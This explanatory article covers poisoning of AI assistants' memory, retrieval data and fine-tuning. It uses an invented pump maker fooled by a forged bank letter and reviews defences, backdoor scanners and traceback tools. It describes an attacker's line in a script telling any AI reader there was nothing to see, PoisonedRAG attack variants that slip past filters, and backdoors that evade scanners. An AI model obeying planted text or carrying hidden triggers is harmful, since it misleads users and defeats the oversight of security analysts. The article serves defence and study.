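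The 50 cases are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many changed a recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

But even a weak effect could add up. Suppose a buyer at the pump maker clicks such a button on Tarn's website and then asks for 60 foundry recommendations over the next year. If the memory is in the context every time and tips one recommendation in 20 towards Tarn, it will change three of them. The buyer could catch a false account number by calling Tarn, but would have little chance of noticing that the assistant would otherwise have put another foundry first.

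## How often does this happen outside the laboratory?

Hardly anyone has counted real cases, so Microsoft's tally of about 50 prompts meant to plant preferences in assistants' memory is unusual. Vectra AI, a security company, says in its guide *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any analyst report or survey it checked. The other evidence is a few incidents, specialists' accounts of what they have seen, and surveys of managers. The incidents are the strongest of these because they show something getting past real defences, while the surveys mostly show what managers worry about.

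### Incidents on record

One of the oldest cases is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from users' posts, and Cisco describes how attackers used racist and obscene messages to make it produce harmful content. Anyone reading Tay's replies could see that something was wrong.

AI search tools are a newer target. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes groups that write false posts for AI systems to pick up. One Reddit group, r/poison, started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Without access to DuckDuckGo's systems, such groups once got its AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Most readers would have doubted that claim, but they would have less reason to doubt a false report that a small foundry had failed an audit.

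Criminals can make money by poisoning the web content that AI assistants use. According to *What is AI Poisoning?* by the security vendor Huntress, attackers publish web pages with fake customer support numbers that connect to scam call centres, and AI assistants then repeat the numbers. This closely resembles the forged letter about Tarn's bank account, although a vendor's general description is weaker evidence than a dated case with a known victim. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers found manipulated web content could influence AI answers. This shows that the method can work, but not how often criminals use it.

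Some incidents that vendors cite aren't data poisoning. Vectra AI argues that the threat is no longer theoretical. Its first example is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Malware can take over a computer without adding false statements to anyone's data. Vectra AI's other example is the experiment with false medical facts, which took place in a laboratory.

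Companies have also faced legal disputes over wrong answers when there was no sign of an attacker. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved a passenger whose grandmother had died. The airline's chatbot said the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

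The ruling doesn't explain why the chatbot was wrong. It may have relied on an old policy, lacked the rule about claims after travel, or had the right policy and misstated it. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place in November 2022, when few companies used generative AI, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Even a legal dispute didn't establish the cause, so a buyer who gets one wrong answer about Tarn is unlikely to find out why.

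### Do companies mostly harm themselves?

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO Online that most examples of poisoning are still demonstrations, not known attacks on working systems. Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks at IBM X-Force, said that much of the concern is supported more by academic studies than by public incident reports. Lee believes the main problem is bad record-keeping, and describes companies that try to use data from 13 locations.

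Lee's view is plausible because every company accumulates old supplier lists, whereas someone has to deliberately forge a letter. But he gave CSO Online no figures on decisions spoiled by bad records, so his comparison rests on experience.

A more common problem can also cost less. In the earlier invented example, accidental errors cost the pump maker $7,000 a month, and one forged letter in the knowledge base had an expected cost of $84,000. The two risks cost the same if a forged letter gets in once every

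$84,000 / $7,000 per month = 12 months.

Accidental errors cost ten times as much as forgeries if a forgery happens once in ten years, but forgeries cost twelve times as much if one happens every month. So even if Lee is right that pollution is far more common, a company that pays large deposits could still lose more to attackers.

CSO Online's *The democratization of AI data poisoning and how to protect your organization* (2026) argues that attackers no longer need expertise, because about 250 documents can distort a model's behaviour. The article is about what attackers could do, and its figure comes from the gibberish experiment, which doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

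### A note to AI in a malicious script

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against attackers, told CSO Online that the company has already caught data poisoning in real attacks. In his example, an attacker expected a security analyst to find a script, fail to understand it and ask an AI system what it did. The attacker included a line in the script telling any AI reading it that there was nothing to see.

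This doesn't fit the definition in CrowdStrike's own *What is data poisoning?*, which describes poisoning as an attack on the dataset used to train a model. The script reached the model only as something to analyse. It is closer to prompt injection, because the attacker addressed the line to the model analysing the script. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has separate entries for prompt injection and data poisoning in its 2026 list for language models.

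Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination), describes poisoning as a change to data that the system will rely on later, so the error can persist across many questions. By this test, the line in the script is not poisoning, because it could affect only an analysis of that script. The forged letter about Tarn does count, because it stays in the shared folder and can mislead every buyer who asks about the account.

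The script would count as poisoning under the broader definition that many practitioners use. But most prompt injections in outside text would count too, so the number of poisoning cases would rise even if attackers did nothing differently.

Meyers described the line as one instance, so CrowdStrike may have stronger examples. He didn't say whether the line fooled any AI system, but the script is evidence that real attackers now write text for AI systems to read. The same attackers could write a false supplier record.

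### What PwC's survey can show

In PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), 52% of security and risk leaders ranked data poisoning among the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for. The share was the same for adversarial attacks, which alter an input so that an AI system misreads it, and 53% for autonomous botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The survey ran from May to July 2026 and covered 3,934 executives in 71 countries, but these percentages are based only on the security and risk leaders among them.

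The question was about preparation, so the figure doesn't mean that half of companies have suffered a poisoning attack. A manager could choose poisoning as an answer after reading about it in the news, while one whose AI assistant had been repeating a forged account number for months might not choose it because nobody had noticed.

Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, adds that the percentages count leaders who put an attack in their top five. How much 52% means therefore depends on the number of attacks on the list. If there were ten and people picked five at random, each attack would get

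5 / 10 = 50%,

and 52% would say very little. With twenty attacks on the list, random picks would give 25%, and 52% would show real concern.

The survey also can't show whether concern about poisoning has grown. In the previous edition, organisations named the AI attacks that worried them most over the next 12 months. According to PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026), 62% named malware that uses AI, 56% AI-assisted attacks through the supply chain, and 48% social engineering with deepfakes. Data poisoning wasn't in the top three, but a manager who worries most about malware can still feel least prepared for poisoning.

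The respondents aren't typical of all companies either, since 36% work for companies with revenues of at least $5 billion and 58% are in Western Europe or North America. PwC also sells cybersecurity advice, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

Companies in the survey reported having, on average, three of seven data risk measures in place across the whole organisation. About half had fully implemented data classification, which sorts data by sensitivity, and a similar share had leak prevention on their main outgoing channels. Both measures help keep data confidential, but neither would correct wrong data such as Tarn's account number.

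### Why the counts are probably too low

Suppose a buyer learns that the assistant gave the wrong account number for Tarn. Finance supplies the right one, and nobody investigates. To find out whether the error was deliberate, someone would need to know which passages the assistant retrieved that day and who added them. Many companies probably don't log this, and without a log they can't tell a forged letter from a clerk's mistake.

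One planted document can also cause several errors that seem unrelated. Meyers compares this to a homeowner who finds water in several rooms and assumes there are 12 leaks, when one pipe is causing all of it. He thinks most organisations might notice the problems without finding the source.

The source is even harder to find when the effect is delayed. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a warning from the security company Forcepoint about hidden text on web pages. An agent can store the text as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

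A company that does find the cause may keep it secret. Bitdefender's *What is Data Poisoning?* cites the security company's survey of 1,200 professionals, in which 55% of security teams had been told to keep a breach quiet. That figure isn't specific to poisoning. If the pump maker did report the stolen deposit, the police and the insurer would probably record it as payment fraud, whether a person or an AI assistant had read the forged letter.

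The number of public cases is therefore

real cases × share noticed × share traced to the data × share made public.

If staff notice 30% of cases, trace 20% of those to a planted document and publish 10% of what they trace, then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6% of cases become public, or about one in 167. These percentages are invented, and other plausible guesses would give one in ten or one in a thousand. Estimating the total number of cases from the few known ones would require better figures for each step.

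It may also be unclear who should count these cases. When PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI, 29% named the technology function, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the head of security or the security function.

Undercounting affects accidents too, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Lee and Meyers. Tarn will eventually call about a missing deposit, and the theft may lead to an investigation. But if the pump maker chooses a more expensive foundry because of an old price list, nobody may ever find out.

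### Cheaper break-ins

Finance's supplier list is harder to tamper with than the shared folder, but an intruder who took over the login of someone who can edit the list could change Tarn's number there. The fraudster's bank account would then pass any later check against the list.

AI is making break-ins cheaper. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) put the median run at 15.4 hours and $168. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

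The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.

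Suppose only one attempt in 100 succeeded against real companies. At $168 per attempt, the average computing cost of a success would be

$168 / 0.01 = $16,800,

which is still far less than Tarn's $300,000 deposit. The attacker would have other costs, including getting hold of a capable model without safeguards and the risk of arrest.

Some attackers already use AI for real break-ins. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. Attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers, so they don't need to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The NCSC says they exploit familiar weaknesses, their activity is currently easy to detect, and basic security measures could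 prevent nearly all of it.

Neither the test nor the NCSC's warning shows intruders altering records to mislead an AI assistant. Someone who has broken into the pump maker can also steal its files or demand a ransom, without waiting for a buyer to ask a question that the assistant would answer from an altered record. Changing an account number becomes more attractive if the company routinely sends large deposits to whatever account the assistant gives.

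## Which measures keep bad data from deciding the outcome?

The forged letter about Tarn's bank account can cost the pump maker its deposit only if it gets into the shared folder, enters the search index, comes up in a search, shapes the answer and gets past whoever sends the money. The company can stop it at any of these points. Measures near the source protect every later answer, but only against the routes the company thought of. Bad data that arrives by any route can be caught by measures near the payment, though these protect only the decisions they cover.

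### Limiting who can add documents

If 400 employees can edit a wiki, the earlier estimate gave a 33% chance that at least one account would fall into the wrong hands within a year. With only 20 editors, the chance under the same assumptions is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

The company can often make this change in the wiki's settings. It can also exclude the folder of incoming letters from the assistant's search, which is a rough version of Biba's rule. Buyers could still open the letters, but a stranger could no longer add text to the assistant's context by sending an attachment.

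Limiting who can edit the wiki doesn't prevent mistakes by the 20 editors, one of whom might copy the forged letter into it in good faith. It also makes some errors last longer, because an engineer who notices a wrong figure can no longer fix it. The company can let everyone suggest changes and a few people accept them, but this only works if somebody reads the suggestions.

The company can require a second person to approve each change to documents that could cause a large loss, such as those containing bank details, safety limits or the list of approved suppliers. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties does the same for purchases. If the pump maker makes 300 such changes a year and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take 50 hours. Checking all of its 20,000 document changes would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and the checkers would soon approve changes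 without reading them. An approver who looks only at the forged letter adds little, so the check has to include something else, such as a call to Tarn.

### Recording where documents came from and when they expire

A useful provenance record shows who supplied a document, how it arrived, who approved it and which version it replaced. In a RAG system, the software has to attach this record to every passage when it splits the document. Otherwise a paragraph from an outside letter looks like a paragraph of company policy.

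The search can then favour better sources. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, which includes the authority of a source in the search score, and Xu and colleagues list a similar method called RA-RAG. In the earlier invented search, the forged letter scored 0.93 and pushed finance's row, at 0.81, out of the top three. Suppose the system multiplied each score by a trust weight of 1 for company records and 0.6 for incoming letters. The letter would then score

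0.93 × 0.6 ≈ 0.56,

and finance's row would return to the top three.

Trust weights wouldn't help against the old supplier list, which is also a company record, or against an intruder who uses a finance employee's login. Somebody also has to set the weights, and many older files have no record of their origin. There is little good evidence on how well the method works. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried source trust in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The source labels identified every planted passage, but only because the researchers had assigned the labels themselves, so they don't count it as a success.

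Expiry dates guard against documents that were once correct but are now outdated. Software has to enforce them by removing expired documents from the index, because Ahmed and colleagues found that models often ignore a date on its own. If a fact changes at a random time and its owner reviews it once a year, the wrong version stays in use for six months on average. A quarterly review cuts this to about six weeks but takes four times as much work, so it makes sense only for facts that change often or cause large losses when wrong.

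Automatic expiry can also turn polluted data into incomplete data. If nobody renews the policy on audits, the assistant can no longer use it. Each document therefore needs a named owner, who gets a reminder a few weeks before it expires. Some documents, such as the warranty terms for pumps sold in 2019, shouldn't expire, but they should state which sales they cover.

### Screening new documents

A company can also have software check new documents for signs of planted text. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a three-layer defence that screens documents as they arrive, ranks retrieved passages by trust, and compares answers from three models made by different companies. In a collection of 2.68 million passages, the defence cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%.

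The researchers then replaced the copy of the question that opened each planted document with a plausible title, leaving the false claim unchanged. All 500 documents they tested now passed the screen, and the other two layers didn't compensate. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% with no defence.

Kumar and Sahaym found the same weakness in other defences. At least 8 of the 21 published defence evaluations they examined used PoisonedRAG passages that contained the target question. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, a filter called RAGuard missed 76% of the planted passages, up from 19%. The 76% figure is the better guide for the pump maker, because a letter announcing a change of bank doesn't begin with the buyer's question.

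Defences can also flag genuine passages, and 12 of the 21 evaluations don't report how often this happens at the setting the defence would use in practice. Suppose the pump maker adds 1,000 documents a month and the screen wrongly flags 5% of them. Staff would have to check 600 false alarms a year to find perhaps one forged letter. If the software deleted flagged documents automatically, it could delete a genuine inspection report.

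A narrower screen is probably still worth having. Like the guard on runbooks, it can check for hidden text and for instructions addressed to an AI system. Legitimate business documents rarely contain either.

### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a planted passage can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that avoids this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know, and software then combines the answers.

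For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. For short written answers, one version counts keywords, each at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose a buyer asks for the maximum pressure of Tarn's standard housing and the search returns eight passages. Seven give the true figure of 16 bar, and one has a typing error and gives 25. An attacker who wants the answer to be 25 plants passages that push true ones out of the results. Each replacement removes a true vote and adds a false one, so after k replacements

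lead of the true answer = (7 − k) − (1 + k) = 6 − 2k.

If an attacker replaces two passages, the true answer still wins by 5 votes to 3, but replacing three produces a 4-to-4 tie. Clever wording doesn't help, because each planted passage counts for only one vote.

This limit lets researchers calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG was certain to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever the attacker wrote. For short written answers, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions. RobustRAG did better than the guarantee in actual attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% against the same models without the defence. The guarantee disappeared when half of the passages were planted.

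RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also has trouble with questions that need two documents, such as the crack report and the delivery note for batch 318 in the earlier example. The software can put passages into small groups, but this leaves fewer votes, so eight passages grouped in pairs give four votes.

Asking several models is not a substitute for separating the passages. The three models in *TriShieldRAG* read the same passages, and agreement among them reached 0.96 while the attack success rate approached 99%. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from separating the passages rather than from using different companies' models.

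Voting can also make polluted data more harmful. If the knowledge base contains six copies of an old policy and one of its replacement, the old policy wins 6 to 1. Similarly, seven passages about Tarn's successful audit could outvote the only report of cracks. A company that uses voting should remove duplicates and old versions first.

Newer methods keep the basic idea. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three passages from the search results and combines them in a way that limits the influence of planted text. In its standard test, only one of the eight retrieved passages was planted. *ShieldRAG* (2026) filters the passages, drafts possible answers and then searches again for evidence on each one. The paper doesn't test an attacker who also plants documents for the second search, such as a fraudster who sends a second letter to confirm the first.

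### Removing passages that look too alike

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a filter that treats close agreement between passages as suspicious. An attacker who plants several texts for one question usually makes them very similar. In one collection, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones.

For simple questions, RAGDefender sorts the retrieved passages into two groups and uses shared keywords to identify which group is probably planted. It uses the size of that group as an estimate of how many passages to remove, then removes that many, starting with those that most resemble others. This needs no extra calls to a language model and took 0.77 seconds per question on average, compared with 9.55 for RobustRAG.

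RAGDefender can work even when most of the passages are planted. With four planted passages for every genuine one, it cut the attack success rate on a Gemini model from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which needs most passages to be genuine, cut it only to 69%.

A single forged letter is harder for RAGDefender to detect because it has no near-copies. When Kim and colleagues planted just one passage, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time in the one set-up they report.

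Kumar and Sahaym ran the published software themselves. When they gave it ten passages, half of them planted, it removed 83% to 88% of the planted ones and 5% to 7% of the genuine ones. When they gave it only the top five search results, it removed 60% to 71% of the planted passages and about 24% of the genuine ones. About one planted passage per question still reached the model.

Genuine company records could cause a worse problem, because they often look alike. Suppose a search returns the forged letter and seven of Tarn's invoices, which all have the same layout and account number. Under its published rules, RAGDefender would probably mistake the invoices for the planted group, remove all seven and leave only the letter. The experiments don't cover this case, because each test question had only one or two correct passages.

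A falling attack success rate can also hide new errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that defences prevented some attacks but could also introduce the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before. If a defence prevented 30 wrong answers and caused 5, the attack success rate would show only a net improvement of 25.

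### Looking up facts that have one authoritative record

The pump maker shouldn't count documents to decide a fact like Tarn's account number, which has one authoritative record, the row in finance's list. If the search returns that row and a forged letter, the vote is tied, and a second forged letter makes it 2 to 1 for the fraudster. Invoices may add votes for the real number, but they can't show whether Tarn changed banks last week.

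The AI tool should look up the account number in the system of record, the database the company treats as authoritative for that fact. When the buyer asks for Tarn's account, a program sends Tarn's supplier number to finance's database, gets back the account field and puts it into the answer unchanged. The model doesn't search for the number or retype it. The forged letter may still be in the shared folder, but the answer no longer depends on it.

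Unlike a search by meaning, a database can also return an empty result. If the quality department keeps a register of inspections, a lookup can distinguish "inspected in October, no defects" from "no inspection on record". The sufficiency checks described earlier try to infer that difference from text.

Lookup returns the wrong number if the database entry is wrong, for example because a clerk mistyped it or an intruder changed it. The program may also look up the wrong company if two suppliers have similar names. If a question about bank details is oddly worded, the program may not recognise it as one and may search documents instead. In that last case, the automatic comparison with finance's list, suggested earlier for payments, would catch a wrong number.

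The main effort is connecting the assistant to each database. That is reasonable for a short list of facts, such as bank details, audit dates, open defects and agreed prices. It won't work for matters of judgement, such as whether Tarn is dependable.

### Stopping an agent from acting on untrusted text

An agent that can make payments needs another control, because it may act before anyone reads its answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines data, the result gets the lower label:

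trusted + trusted = trusted
trusted + untrusted = untrusted.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each action. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a more recent agent system that uses the same basic rule. The software allows a serious action only if the model's decision to take it is based only on trusted sources. If the agent has read the forged letter, the software blocks the payment, however convincing the letter is.

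With this rule alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first outside email. Biba's low-water mark had the same drawback. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the main model can pass to other tools without reading its contents. The agent can then forward a supplier's untrusted message to a colleague, as long as the colleague's address comes from trusted data. For a payment, the pump maker could require a trusted account number and amount but allow any text in the reference line.

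If the agent needs a fact from the hidden text, a separate model that can't use tools reads the text and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A company may choose to accept such answers because they leave an attacker little room for manipulation. But an attacker who wants it to look as if Tarn passed its audit needs only a false yes, so the answer to that question should come from the quality department's register.

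CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model writes a plan as a short program, using only the user's request, and another model reads the outside text. The software that runs the plan records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every action. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an attacker changes a recipient's address in a document. CaMeL is designed to block the resulting transfer of data. A changed account number in a supplier's letter is a similar case.

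On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when the rules suited the task, and CaMeL stopped nearly all of them. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that agents with such controls can complete up to 30% fewer tasks. They point out that this figure compares agents following the rules without any human help with unrestricted agents. In practice, a person can approve a blocked step.

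Their own system, Prudentia, gives the agent the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut the number of times a person had to step in by a factor of up to 1.9. But if a user hastily approved the forged letter, the system would treat everything in it as trusted, including the account number.

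Labels show where data came from but not whether the data are true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, results from a corporate database count as trusted. If the pump maker gave its whole knowledge base that label, the forged letter and the old supplier list would both be trusted, and the payment could go ahead. The label should depend on who can write to each source, so finance's list could be trusted, but a folder that accepts suppliers' attachments could not. Anything the agent saves should keep its label. Otherwise, a supplier profile based on the forged letter could later be treated as a trusted company record.

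### Confirming with a person

The last check before a payment is to call Tarn on a phone number the company had before the letter arrived. If the call catches 95% of the forgeries that get that far, the expected loss from one forged letter in the earlier example falls from $84,000 to $4,200.

Calling about 200 large or unusual payments a year would take 50 hours at 15 minutes a call. Calling about every small invoice would take far more time and prevent little, so the company should set a threshold and also call whenever a supplier's bank details change.

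The right source depends on the question. Tarn can confirm its bank account, but it has a reason to play down cracks in its housings, so the buyer should ask the quality department about those.

### Where a small company should start

A small company can't do all of this at once. It makes sense to begin with cheap measures that prevent the largest losses:

1. Call suppliers before paying large deposits or accepting new bank details. This needs no software, and it works whether the wrong number came from a forged letter, an old list or an intruder in finance's database.
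2. Don't let an agent send payments or change supplier records until the product has trust labels or a similarly strict check. Waiting costs only some convenience.
3. Take account numbers and other critical facts from the system of record. If connecting the database is too expensive, the assistant can give a link to finance's list instead of a number.
4. Reduce what the assistant searches and who can edit it. Incoming letters and documents without an owner should go first. This is mostly a matter of settings, although staff will lose some useful answers.
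5. Give owners and expiry dates to the hundred or so documents that staff ask about most. Old records may well cause more errors than attackers do, but this takes continuing work and most of the errors are cheaper.
6. Leave voting and similarity filters until last. They are weakest where a fact has only one good record, and Kim and colleagues note that commercial products such as Windows Copilot don't let customers add their own filter. A company whose assistant relies heavily on the public web has more reason to try voting early, because several independent pages may cover the same fact.

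## How can a company find bad data and undo its effects?

Some bad data will get past all of these measures, so the pump maker also needs ways to notice it and repair the damage. The obvious method is to check a random sample of the assistant's answers. If bad data affect a share p of answers, then n independent checks find at least one affected answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose bad data affect 0.1% of answers, or 10 of the 10,000 that staff receive in a month. For a 95% chance of finding one, the company needs

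n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 checks.

Doing 3,000 checks at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If bad data affected 1% of answers, about 300 checks would be enough. Both numbers are sufficient only if checkers recognise every wrong answer. If they miss half of them, the company needs twice as many checks.

Random checks can therefore find a common problem, such as an old price list that turns up in many answers, but they are a poor way to find the forged letter about Tarn. Suppose only two of the month's 10,000 questions are about Tarn's bank account. If the company checks a random share f of all answers, the chance of missing both is (1 − f)². To reduce this chance to 5%, the company would have to check about 7,800 answers, and it might lose the deposit before it finished.

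Even that many checks may miss a backdoor, because p is zero for questions that don't contain the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter wrote 512 short texts without being given a question. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

### What to test instead

The pump maker can focus its tests on questions where it knows the right answer and a wrong one would be expensive. Every night, a program could query the assistant, in several wordings, for the account numbers of all 200 regular suppliers and compare the replies with finance's list. This could expose the forged letter the day after it entered the index, before any buyer had asked about Tarn. The program should have the same access rights as a buyer, because the assistant may search different files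 for different users. This check wouldn't detect a wrong number in finance's own list.

The company can also deliberately damage a copy of its knowledge base. It could plant forged letters, put back old supplier lists and remove inspection reports, then count how often the assistant gives a wrong answer and how often staff notice. A few dozen trials give only a rough estimate. The copy has to stay separate from the real knowledge base, or the forged letters could mislead a buyer.

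### Scanning a model for backdoors

Testing can't cover every possible trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that instead tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and scores each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and unlike its usual answers. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply. It doesn't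 need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

The scanner might do worse on a backdoor that favours a supplier. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. In the last step, they used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that recommends Tarn would probably need its own test. The Harry Potter experiment also gives some reason to doubt the first step, although it used only one setting and very short texts.

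### Poisoning without a trigger phrase

Poisoned fine-tuning data could also teach the assistant to mention Tarn whenever someone asks for a list of foundries. The task then sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to recover. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models poisoned this way, and it flagged none. It flagged only two of four models that did have a trigger phrase.

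One method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Software gives both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how differently they rate the possible next tokens. For the three tasks with the largest differences, both models then generate answers, and the software looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's.

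The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed had only partly worked. Among the Llama models, it identified the task in 45 of the 53 where the planted text appeared in at least 60% of answers, but in only 11 of the other 55. Those weaker attacks could still matter to a company, since a model that adds Tarn to 40% of its lists could influence many purchases.

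The method would also have trouble with some purchasing questions. It ignores words that are already in the prompt, so it wouldn't count Tarn's name if a buyer asked the assistant to choose between Tarn and two other foundries. Fine-tuning on clean data could cause false alarms, because the pump maker's past decisions mention Tarn often. The one clean model that the method flagged had picked up the phrase "make sure" from its training data. An attacker can avoid detection by varying the planted words. One attack escaped the second step by rotating through five aliases.

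### When the model is only available as a service

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on models available to customers only through a provider's service. *Localize-and-Detect* doesn't need the files, but it does need answers from both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Not every provider supplies these.

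A company may be able to skip the step that uses the probabilities, because it already knows what it uses the assistant for. When Sun and colleagues told the software which task to examine, it detected 49 of the 53 successful attacks on Llama models and raised no false alarms in 430 tests on clean models. The remaining check uses only ordinary answers, so the pump maker could have both models write 90 lists of foundries and compare them. It should check only a few important tasks, because checking all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

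This comparison fails if the base model was already poisoned in pretraining, because both models may then behave the same way. The pump maker can instead give the assistant quotes from Tarn and a rival, then swap the names and leave the prices and fault rates unchanged. If the assistant recommends Tarn both times, its recommendation depends on the name rather than the figures. The test can't show whether anyone planted that bias, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless the quotes happen to contain the trigger.

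The provider has to do any checks inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers detected almost perfectly, from a backdoored model's internal activity, when it was about to misbehave. The models were built for the experiments, so the results don't show that the classifiers would work as well on a commercial model. A customer can ask whether the provider runs such checks, and can ask for notice before the model changes so that it can repeat its own tests.

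### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

Suppose the nightly test reports a wrong account number for Tarn. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method that starts from the question and the wrong answer. It fetches the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the passages that do, searches again, and stops when it has found at least five harmless ones.

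In tests with three attacks on three collections, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. Because it does not check whether a passage is true, it should also find an old supplier list that nobody planted. The company can then ask the question again without the flagged passages. If the same wrong answer comes back, the cause is probably something else, such as the model's training.

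RAGForensics can't find a missing document. If the assistant approved Tarn because it never received the report on cracks, the method might flag the summary of last autumn's audit, which is true and supports approval. Deleting that summary would leave the company with even less information.

Planted instructions can also mislead the model that judges the passages. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted passages in one collection and 87% in another under one such attack. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgment. It combines how high a passage ranks in the search, how well its meaning fits the question, and how much it contributes to the wrong answer. In the main tests, RAGOrigin missed less than 1% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. It took about two seconds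 per case on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Both systems depend on users reporting errors honestly. An employee working with a fraudster could report Tarn's real account number as wrong, and the software might then flag finance's own record, so someone should read each flagged passage before deleting it.

A flagged passage may also be mostly correct. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes software that hides one retrieved passage at a time and reruns the question. After finding the passage that most affects the answer, the software repeats the process with that passage's sentences, then with shorter phrases. In the paper's example, an assistant says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the software traces the error to one false sentence. The pump maker could similarly correct one line in a long supplier guide and keep the rest.

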